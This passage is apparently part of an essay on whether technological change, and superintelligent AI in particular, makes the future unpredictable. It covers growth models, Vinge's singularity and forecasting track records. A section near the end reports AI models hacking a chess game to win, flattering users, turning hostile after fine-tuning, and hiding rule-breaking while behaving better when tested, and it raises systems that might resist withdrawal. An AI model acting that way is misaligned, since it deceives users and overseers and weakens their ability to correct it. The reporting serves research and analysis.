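Popper's argument fits inventions that depend on new phenomena best. Nobody could have planned for nuclear power before knowing about fission. When an invention combines known parts, a forecaster could in principle have listed it in advance, along with every other possible combination. That would not make the forecaster an inventor, because the list wouldn't show which combinations were worth anything. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on the economics of innovation, quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that to invent is to choose.

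The list of possible combinations soon becomes far too long. The four fields in the speed version can combine in only 11 ways: six pairs, four groups of three, and all four together. But each field contains many techniques, and 20 techniques give 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more. A 21st technique adds only 20 pairs but doubles the total to about 2.1 million.

Most combinations fail, either because the parts don't work together or because nobody wants the result, as with the article's example of chicken ice cream. A combination that does work must still beat what people already use, and this gets harder as technology improves. The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors on research productivity, modelled this in 2021. In the article's explanation, the quality of new combinations follows a bell curve centred on zero. An inventor whose best existing technology scores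 0 needs to try two combinations, on average, to find a better one. At a score of 1 the average is about six, and at 5 it is more than three million.

Even useful inventions rarely open up new fields. Arthur says most new technologies serve only their own purpose, and few become building blocks for others.

### Weitzman's limit

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) models growth as the result of combining existing ideas. He compares invention to plant breeding at a research station, where researchers cross existing varieties to get better ones and can then cross each successful result with all the others. His main conclusion is that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to turn a large number of possible ideas into something usable.

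*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with 100 starting ideas. In each round, inventors test every untried pair, and 1% of those pairs produce a new idea. The table shows this calculation, rounded down. The last column uses the article's assumption that each test costs $1 million and compares the total with US output in 2020 ($21 trillion).

| Round | Ideas available | New pairs to test | Cost as a share of US output |
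|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 7.5% |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 730% |

In the first six rows, the number of ideas determines the growth rate, which eventually rises. In round 6, testing every pair would cost more than seven times the country's total output. From then on, inventors have more candidates than they can ever test, so progress depends on how much the economy can spend on testing. If the share of good ideas stays constant, the economy settles into steady exponential growth.

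Once there are more possible inventions than people can test, guessing which one will come next is hopeless, but the overall rate of growth becomes easier to predict than it was during the explosion. An economist could forecast that rate without being able to name any future product, which weakens the link between rapid invention and an unforeseeable future.

The steady growth depends on the assumption that 1% of the pairs always work, which may be false. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if ideas get harder to combine. If they get easier to combine, growth can become infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. In Jones's model, growth is steady because better combinations become rarer at a rate that offsets the growing number of possible combinations. But he assumes that inventors can sort through the possibilities without using any resources and test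 only the promising ones. If sorting used resources, progress in his model would slow down.

AI might do some of that sorting. In the model in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019), researchers get worse at searching as the number of possible combinations grows. AI could help them search and point them to existing knowledge they would otherwise miss. But Agrawal and colleagues argue that the number of combinations eventually exceeds what any system can search. With 266 ideas, there are about as many possible combinations as atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason not to try checking every combination, but good inventors don't do that anyway. Chess also has far more possible games than anyone could examine, yet computers became much better than people at choosing moves.

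### Was 1800 any different?

When Alessandro Volta announced the electric battery in 1800, nobody could have described the electromagnetic telegraph in detail, because it relied on a link between electric currents and magnetism that Hans Christian Ørsted did not find until 1820. Popper's argument therefore applied to Volta's contemporaries as fully as it applies to people now. It may show that part of the future is always hidden, but it can't show that the future is harder to foresee now than it was in 1800.

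New ideas may now affect ordinary life sooner than they once did. Michael Faraday discovered in 1831 how to generate electricity with a moving magnet, and Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Someone in 1831 predicting daily life twenty years ahead could safely have ignored Faraday. By contrast, ChatGPT appeared five years after the paper that introduced the transformer. If the gap keeps shrinking, more of the next twenty years will depend on ideas nobody has had yet. But short gaps are not new. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima, and doctors were using X-rays within months of their discovery in 1895. Comin and Hobijn's long record suggests that the average lag has been falling for two centuries, so the recent shortening looks more like an old trend than a break from the past.

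The argument from combinations could show that the present is special only if the number of usable combinations is growing faster than before. Combining old ideas is not new. Klein (2015), in *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress*, quotes a Santa Fe Institute press release saying that most new patents combine existing ideas and "pretty much always have", even though fundamentally new core technologies now arrive more slowly. In the model of Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), people have combined or modified the goods around them in the same way for at least 200,000 years. In that model, the process was certain to produce a very long period of slow change and then a sudden takeoff, which they identify with the Industrial Revolution.

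If Koppl and colleagues are right, an explosion of combinations doesn't require a break in how people invent, and the most dramatic explosion began more than two centuries ago. Their model is hard to test, though, because there has been only one industrial revolution to compare it with, and a model in which a takeoff must happen eventually would have fitted almost any date.

Evidence that people can test candidates with fewer resources, or that more of the candidates they test succeed, would support the thesis. Chip-making points the other way, since each doubling takes many more researchers than it used to. AI may be changing this in programming and much of mathematics, where a computer can check the result using very few resources. Elsewhere the limit in Weitzman's model still holds. For example, researchers had to test Evo's phage genomes in a laboratory to find the few that worked. Testing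 a medicine can take ten years, so an AI that proposed a thousand times as many drugs of the same quality would mostly lengthen the queue for testing.

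## Would machines smarter than people make the future unpredictable?

Slow testing delays even the cleverest inventor, which gives other people time to study the inventor's proposals. Vinge thought that studying them would no longer help once the inventors were smarter than people. Evidence on growth rates and research costs can't settle his argument, because it is about whether people could understand the proposals, not how quickly they would arrive.

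### The wall and the goldfish

Vinge ran into this problem as a writer. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose mind is amplified by a computer, and he later tried to write a sequel of sorts about the first amplified human. According to his account, quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the technical explainer site Arbital, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can easily describe a character who is stronger or richer than he is, but to write a much smarter one, he would have to come up with the character's ideas.

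In his 1993 paper, Vinge extended this difficulty to every forecaster. Their models assume that people make the discoveries and decisions, so smarter minds would create the "opaque wall". He thought this would take what he called strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind and not just a faster one. He called a human-like mind that merely ran very fast "weakly" superhuman, and compared it to a dog's mind running at high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight.

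In interviews, Vinge liked to compare Mark Twain and a goldfish as visitors to the present. Twain, brought here by a time machine, would need a day or two to catch up, because someone could explain the modern world to him, but no one could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge expected people to be in the goldfish's position once machines were smarter than they are, and he told *Wired* that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point" (Kelly 1995, *Singular Visionary*).

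If technology merely speeds up, people in 2035 may be as surprised as Twain, but like him they could understand the changes once someone explained them. In Vinge's version of the thesis, even an explanation will not help them understand.

### Predicting a chess program

An analogy with goldfish can't prove anything about people, but there is also a logical argument for the thesis. Yudkowsky stated it using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you must play at its level, because a player who could always predict its next move could make that move in her own games and play as well as Deep Blue.

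The logic is sound, but it applies only to predicting every move. Someone could guess half of Deep Blue's moves correctly, or predict something other than its moves, without contradicting the argument. Someone who doesn't understand chess could even predict every move by running a copy of the program on an equally fast computer. That person would play as well as Deep Blue, but only by using the copy.

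Chess players also have a good way of predicting results. The physicist Arpad Elo designed a rating system that turns the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Here the gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's. With no gap, the formula gives 50%. Each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. For an engine rated 800 points above its opponent, the exponent is −2 and the expected score is 1/1.01, or 99%. Today's best engines are rated roughly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest rating any human has reached, but the comparison is loose because engines earn their ratings mostly against one another.

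Suppose the weaker player guesses each of the engine's moves correctly half the time, which is a generous estimate. Her chance of foreseeing all 40 of its moves in a game is one half to the 40th power, or about one in a trillion. She can still be 99% sure that she will lose. If the engine improves, she will guess fewer of its moves but be even surer of losing.

### Outcomes without means

Arbital, where Yudkowsky wrote most of the material on AI, calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets smarter, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their result. Deep Blue's programmers could no longer foresee its moves once they had built a better chess player than themselves, but they still knew it would try to win.

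In a thought experiment, a spectator writes down the probability that Deep Blue will play each legal move before each of its turns. If there are 20 moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she gives each one 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. On any single turn her forecast for the two programs is the same, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she should conclude that it has found something better than she could see, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. She can predict the result because she knows how Deep Blue picks its moves, and her list of probabilities doesn't include that information.

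People can sometimes predict what an agent will do even without knowing its goal. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that its builders wanted to carry electricity without waste, without knowing what the electricity was for. Many different goals require energy, materials and the ability to keep working, so it is reasonable to expect almost any capable agent to seek them.

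In some simple domains, a superintelligence's results would be entirely predictable. Any adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could play no better and would draw against anyone who had learned to.

This account needs a measure of competence as well as a goal. The 99% comes from a rating based on a long record of games. No comparable record exists for running a company or a country, so a forecaster would have to judge a new machine's general ability from much weaker evidence.

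### The 1998 exchange

Critics had made several of these points long before. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes how the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list. Most of the invited critics thought machines might well surpass people, but many rejected the claim that the result would be unknowable.

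The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims that people called the "singularity": that technological progress becomes extremely fast (verticality), that superintelligence arrives, and that beyond some point people can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom argued that unpredictability could be false even if the other two were true.

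Bostrom predicted that superintelligent machines would probably spread through space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light. If many of them competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour. He also reasoned that because people will build the first superintelligence, they should be able to influence its values, and its advanced technology would then let it reshape the world to fit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and expect the world to move towards one of the corresponding end states. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis.

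Bostrom acknowledged that this knowledge might be limited. If the machine valued pleasure above all, forecasters might still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, or imagine what living in the resulting world would feel like. In that sense people might really resemble goldfish, though they could still predict a good deal.

The weak point is the assumption about values. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the difficulty of giving a machine the intended values as one of the main dangers. If Bostrom was right in 2014, the list of likely end states has to include many that nobody wanted, which makes it too long to be useful.

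Hanson criticized the goldfish comparison for assuming that a mind can understand only minds at or below its own level. He thought the important difference was whether a mind can handle abstract ideas in general. A goldfish fails to understand people because it understands nothing abstractly. People have language, logic and sciences of the mind, so they could learn a lot about minds much more capable than theirs, and a group can understand what no single member does. He concluded, "I see no sharp horizon, blocking all view of things beyond." He expected the future to be uncertain, perhaps a little more than usual.

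Hanson's point is strong as a claim about what people could understand with enough time, but weaker for forecasting, which has a deadline. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any step a computer can, but at one step per second she would need about 32 million years to follow one second of work by a machine that performs a million billion steps per second. So people need a shortcut, such as knowing the machine's goal, and it isn't obvious that every mind can be summarized in a way people can use.

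The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" meant. If it means that every possible future is equally likely, the claim is ridiculous, because physics already rules many futures out. In 1982, for example, researchers used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People may therefore find many more such limits without new physics. But Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could foresee how social, political and economic institutions would change, which is what most people want to know.

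In a mailing list debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that people might be able to predict some simple things about superintelligent minds. Insects understand nothing about people, he wrote, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that covers people too. Butterflies avoid large animals, which protects them from collectors, and fleas and cockroaches live very well alongside humans. This shows that prediction doesn't require understanding, but such predictions can miss serious threats. A butterfly's instincts can't predict a decision to build a car park on its meadow.

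Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, worried about the idea's effect on discussion. In a passage that the writer Damien Broderick quoted in a comment, Sandberg distinguished a prediction horizon from a "Transcension", in which people turn into something unknowable. He thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version because many discussions of it ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about that world, much as believers say "It is the Will of God". Hanson quoted the same comparison and added that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for trying to think further. A true claim can also discourage people, so this is no evidence that the thesis is false, but people who accept it without checking can't find out whether it is true.

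### What Vinge conceded

Vinge replied to each critic. He noticed that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that machines could match humans, while this group mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's claim that a human-level mind can understand higher ones at least in a general way. He reduced his position to the claims that people might create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that intelligence produced would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

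That is much weaker than "completely unknowable". One patient's illness can be harder to understand than the previous patient's without being a mystery. Vinge said that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. Perhaps the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a human's, but would receive extraordinarily good hunches from its unconscious processes. People could imagine such a mind fairly well, since most of what happens in their own heads is unconscious too.

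Vinge kept speculating about superhuman minds, usually after admitting that he shouldn't, and said that if the change came slowly, such speculation was "a matter of life and death." In the list debate that Finney and colleagues took part in, Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans.

Ten years later, Vinge still disagreed with his critics. In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after his death, Vinge said he was probably more convinced than most people that nobody could see past the event horizon, and that a goldfish could not understand the interview they were having. But he added that this might not matter if people became smarter along the way. He recalled meeting the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended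 to "ride that curve" and expected the whole change to look smooth and clear to him. On Moravec's view, the horizon depends on who is looking. The goldfish comparison also came up in one of Vinge's last interviews, which the podcaster Mark Pesce recorded in 2019.

Moravec's answer works only for people who keep up with the machines. Others might rely on a machine's predictions. Someone watching a chess game at home can run an engine and see at once which player is winning and which move is best. Similarly, a person with a superintelligent adviser could ask what another superintelligence will do next, but she would need a reason to trust the answer.

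### Do developers know what their models will do?

The strongest replies to Vinge assume that people can know what a machine is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers knew because they wrote the rule it used to judge positions. Developers of today's language models instead train a model and then test it to find out how it behaves.

Predictions based on a machine's goals have had a mixed record since 2025, and a chess experiment is one of the best examples. In February 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported what happened when language models with access to a computer had to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%, for example by editing the file that stored the position so that Stockfish resigned. A forecaster who knew only that the model's goal was to win would have been right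 about its aim but would have badly misjudged what "win" covered, because the instruction didn't mention the unwritten rules that every human player takes for granted.

OpenAI also misjudged an ordinary product update. On 25 April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users and praised bad ideas, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI said the results of its standard tests and of a trial with a small share of users had looked good. A few expert testers had said something felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway. The developers hadn't meant to reward flattery, and they learned about the problem from the public.

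In February 2025, a team led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans reported a more surprising result, which *Nature* published in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected, according to a follow-up paper by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues.

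Specialists failed to predict the effect, but they soon understood it well enough to reverse it. By June 2025 OpenAI researchers had found a pattern of activity inside such models that resembled a villainous character, and a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. The case resembles that of Comte and the stars, but it took only months.

Developers can also steer a model's behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained the model o3 to apply written rules against deception. Across a wide range of tests, the rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced the bad behaviour, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

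A model also may not always have a stable goal. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a January 2026 paper by a team led by Alexander Hägele, split models' errors into systematic ones, which push in the same direction every time, and erratic ones, which differ between attempts. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the erratic share became. In several settings, larger models were more erratic than smaller ones. An agent like that behaves partly like RandomBlue, so a forecaster who knows its goal can predict less about where it will end up.

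These findings don't support the goldfish argument, because none of these models was smarter than its developers in general, and most of the surprises came from training methods whose side effects nobody fully understands. But the findings weaken the replies to Vinge. Bostrom's tracks and Arbital's account are most useful when the machine's goal is known, and at present developers learn a good deal about their models' goals by watching what they do. A surprise is tolerable in a system that people can withdraw after three days, but learning about goals this way would be much riskier with a system that could prevent its withdrawal.

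### What a known goal leaves open

Knowing a superintelligence's goal would let us predict only part of the future. A chess game has just three possible results, and we can predict that Stockfish will beat a weaker player because its goal is to win. If a superintelligence's known goal were to cure cancer, a forecaster could expect fewer cancer deaths, but she couldn't tell from the goal how much land the laboratories would take, what the treatments would cost, or who would own them. People care a great deal about details like these, unlike the square on which they lose a chess game to Stockfish.

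Luck also makes it harder to predict results from competence. A much better chess player nearly always wins, but a much better backgammon player often loses a single game because of the dice. Chance plays a similar role in much of the world. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Anderson and Lawrence, who argue that the complexity of the environment limits how much any mind can predict, and so how intelligent it can become. If they are right, a superintelligence would be less powerful than Vinge feared, and its success would be harder to count on than a chess engine's.

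### Many machines at once

Vinge's critics could also argue that a market can be predictable even when its individual traders aren't. Nobody can say which shares a particular trading program will buy in the next second, but investors can be confident that a large company's shares will cost almost the same on two exchanges, because any program that detected a gap would trade until it closed. This is Bostrom's point about economics, and people can make such predictions without being as clever as the programs. The same could be true of superintelligent traders, as long as there are many of them, they compete, and none can dominate the others.

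Averages are only reliable when the members of a group fail independently. If 1,000 AI assistants each have a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given day, and their errors are independent, there will be about ten errors a day and rarely more than 20, so a manager can plan for them. If the assistants are copies of one model and all fail in the same circumstances, the average is still ten, but there will be no errors on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the other. Many companies now build on the same few models, so the second case is more realistic for AI assistants than for human employees.

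On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, partly because automated programs were rapidly selling to one another. Each program followed rules its owner had chosen, and none was nearly as intelligent as a person.

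## How far ahead can technology be forecast?

People have been forecasting technology for more than a century, and many of those forecasts are now old enough to check. Some rely on a person's judgement of what engineers will be able to build, while others extend a measured trend, usually a falling cost. The trend forecasts have been more accurate, and forecasters can also estimate their likely error in advance.

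### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

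In Muehlhauser's (2016) *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap long-distance communication, widespread business computers, satellite broadcasts straight to homes, and many uses for lasers. Their worst ratings went to forecasts of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and digging, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

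It is hard to say whether 45% is good, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same list, but the forecasters' confidence is easier to fault. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive by 2000, partly because they listed 25 "less likely" ideas separately, with chances of up to about 83%. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

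Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than about 50%. He credits the steady trends in computing, which were already visible in 1967. That may be true, but nearly every forecast on the list predicts that something will work. Someone optimistic about every field would score best in whichever one advanced most, so the 80% could mean only that computing boomed. Telling the two explanations apart requires forecasts that can be too high or too low, such as forecasts of a price.

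Earlier forecasters did about as well as those of 1967. Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that less than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts were hardly better than anyone else. The 1967 forecasts don't look clearly worse than these, as they should if foresight had collapsed as technology advanced. But different people chose and scored the two sets, so a small difference between them would mean little.

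### Three novelists and Ray Kurzweil

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether past thinkers had been bad at predicting the distant future. He paid a small firm, Arb Research, to search the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions about technology. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The table gives the scores for predictions at least 30 years ahead, from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). The last column counts every unclear case and near miss as a failure.

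| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Share right, without unclear cases | Share right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction, meaning how surprising it would have been when the author made it. Among the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition being planned. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would float a foot or two above the road.

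Karnofsky concluded that the three were mediocre but not clueless. He had a stake in the answer, since he was arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. A stricter scorer would give lower marks, both for the near misses and for some of the predictions that Arb marked as right. Those predictions say only that something "may well" happen, which is true whether or not it does.

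Kurzweil's record is more disputed. In 2010 he scored 147 of his own predictions about 2009, most of them from a book he published in 1999. He called 115 entirely correct and 12 more essentially correct, or 86% in all. Volunteers on LessWrong later scored the 1999 predictions and, according to Karnofsky, found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false for 2009. For the 2019 predictions, made twenty years ahead, 52% of the ratings were "false", and false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one.

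Even those figures may overstate Kurzweil's accuracy. They add up all the volunteers' votes, and volunteers could skip predictions, so the totals don't show what share of the predictions came true. If one averages the ratings for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 about 2019 round to "true". A person who makes bold predictions and is ten years early on most of them may still have noticed something important, but only if the bold predictions are the ones that came true. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, but American life expectancy rose by less than two years over the whole decade.

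### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Much of this disagreement comes from wording. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong objected. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years after the prediction, but if "space travel" means trips that ordinary people can buy, Heinlein was far too early.

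Even forecasts with exact numbers can be hard to score. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion. A strict scorer would mark the forecast wrong, but an error of 4% would have been small enough for planning food supplies. The forecaster needed to say in advance how large an error was acceptable. A forecast may also be impossible to check because it depends on a statistic that a government has since stopped collecting or never published.

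Scorers don't agree on how many predictions a text contains. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked GPT-4o to list the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, and it found between 6 and 17, depending on the run. The model o1 was more consistent, finding between 12 and 17. Ten of the predictions it listed matched ones that Arb's human scorers had found, and it gave seven of those the same score as Arb did.

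Forecasts also survive selectively, because people keep and reprint the ones that came true. People still cite Bill Gates's 1995 memo to Microsoft's managers about the coming importance of the internet as an example of foresight. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, who had succeeded him as chief executive, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get any significant market share. Ballmer had much the same staff and information to draw on as Gates. Either example alone would give a misleading picture of how well insiders can foresee the future of their industry. Karnofsky's choice of novelists reduces this bias, but Arb could find only about a third of their non-fiction, and publishers are more likely to have preserved a good essay than a foolish one.

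### Forecasts 25 years ahead

A researcher can avoid both problems by writing precise questions, asking for probabilities and keeping every answer. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score forecasts that people had made 25 years ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged which countries' borders would change.

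On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the other educated forecasters 0.057 (lower is better). When forecasters put the chance above 50%, specialists were wrong 23% of the time and the others 45%. The specialists' score rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. About 12% of the listed cases came true within 25 years. Someone who had known that figure in advance and applied it to every country would have scored about 0.10, twice the specialists' score at 25 years.

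Border changes were much harder to forecast. Specialists did no better than the others, and errors grew two and a half times as fast. At 25 years both groups scored about 0.15, barely better than the 0.17 that someone would have scored knowing only that 23% of the listed borders would change. The follow-up paper *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measures how well forecasters ranked the likely cases above the unlikely ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For nuclear forecasts at 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and the others 0.89.

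Tetlock and colleagues admit that they picked easy questions in a calm period of history. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero, partly because the scale offered nothing between zero and 10%. These limits make the study a poor guide to forecasting technology in general, but it does refute the claim that nobody can foresee anything 25 years ahead. It also suggests why some events can be forecast further ahead than others. A government needs many years to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists can watch it happen, whereas a border can move in a week.

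### Forecasts from trends

Researchers can measure how quickly technology forecasts lose accuracy. In the best-known attempt, *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond modeled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. They applied the model to historical data on 53 technologies, according to *Technological Parasitism* (2019).

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. To make a forecast, one takes the average yearly change over the past and extends it from today's cost. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Shocks accumulate, because a bad year moves the starting point for every later year. The past average is also only an estimate of the true drift, and any error in it repeats every year. Together these give a typical error of about

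K × √(T + T²/m)

where K is the typical size of one year's shock, T is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The T comes from the accumulated shocks and the T²/m from the misjudged drift. At first the shocks cause most of the error. Once T is larger than m, when the forecaster is looking further ahead than her data reach back, the misjudged drift matters more.

Suppose K is 0.15, so that the cost in a typical year lands about 15% above or below the trend, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. For a forecast ten years ahead, T + T²/m is 10 + 5 = 15. Multiplying the square root of 15 by 0.15 gives a logarithmic error of 0.58, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.8. So about two times in three, the real cost will lie between the forecast divided by 1.8 and the forecast multiplied by 1.8.

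The forecast error reaches a factor of two about 13 years ahead. The table shows how this horizon changes with the size of the shocks, the speed of the process, and the precision the forecaster needs.

| Process | Years until the typical error is a factor of 1.2 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.15, 20 years of data | 1.4 | 13 | 59 |
| Shocks twice as large (K = 0.30) | 0.4 | 4.4 | 26 |
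| Same process at twice the speed, 10 years of data | 0.7 | 6.5 | 30 |

In the last row, change happens twice as fast, so 10 years of data give the forecaster as much information as 20 did before. With 20 years of data at the new speed, her forecasts would stay within a factor of two for 7.7 years instead of 6.5.

The speed version of the thesis is partly right, because faster change shortens the prediction horizon. But the error grows smoothly, so there is no date at which prediction suddenly fails. The horizon also depends on how precise the forecast must be. In the first row, a factory manager who must set next year's prices to within 20% has a horizon of 17 months, while a government that needs only the right order of magnitude can look ahead for decades.

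The drift does not appear in the formula, so if the shocks are the same size, a cost that falls by 30% a year is as easy to forecast as one that falls by 3%. In Farmer and Lafond's data, however, the technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. People who say that technology is moving too fast to predict may therefore be mistaking the effect of larger shocks for an effect of speed.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from past dates, using only earlier data, and comparing them with what happened. Errors grew the further ahead they forecast, roughly in line with the theory once they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. Those runs make real errors larger than the simple formula gives, so the horizons in the table are somewhat too long.

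The method has two weaknesses that matter more. The 53 technologies had improved steadily enough for someone to keep records of them, so a forecaster can't use their history to judge whether a new invention will improve as steadily. The formula also assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones. In October 2007, a forecaster who extended the fall in the cost of reading a human genome since 2001 would have predicted a cost of about $1.3 million four years later. The actual cost was about 170 times lower because of a switch to new sequencing machines, which no one could have predicted from the earlier prices.

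### Solar power and the official forecasts

Energy is a good field for comparing judgement with trends, because governments and international agencies publish long-range forecasts and keep them on record. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power, and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. In 2024 alone it added more than twice the total the agency had projected for 2030.

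The agency describes these projections as scenarios that show where existing policies would lead, not as predictions of policy. That explains part of the miss, since China and other countries later did much more to support solar power, but it doesn't explain the errors about cost. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues, an Oxford team that included Farmer, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large computer models that researchers use to plan climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year.

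Over ten years, the average projected fall of 2.6% a year adds up to 23%, while the actual fall of 15% a year adds up to 80%. The average projection for 2020 was therefore too high by a factor of almost four. A forecaster in 2010 who ignored the models and extended the long-run fall in solar costs, about 10% a year, would have expected a 65% fall. Her forecast would have been too high by a factor of about 1.8. With 30 years of data and a K of 0.15, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.7 after ten years, so her error would have been about as large as she should have expected.

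The models did so badly partly because their builders had put in limits, such as a minimum cost for solar power and a maximum speed of installation. Each limit seemed prudent, but prices kept falling below the assumed minimum. Clarke would have called the builders' caution a failure of nerve.

Official forecasts have also been too high. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Here too, cost trends were a better guide than the official forecast, because by the mid-1970s American reactors were getting more expensive to build.

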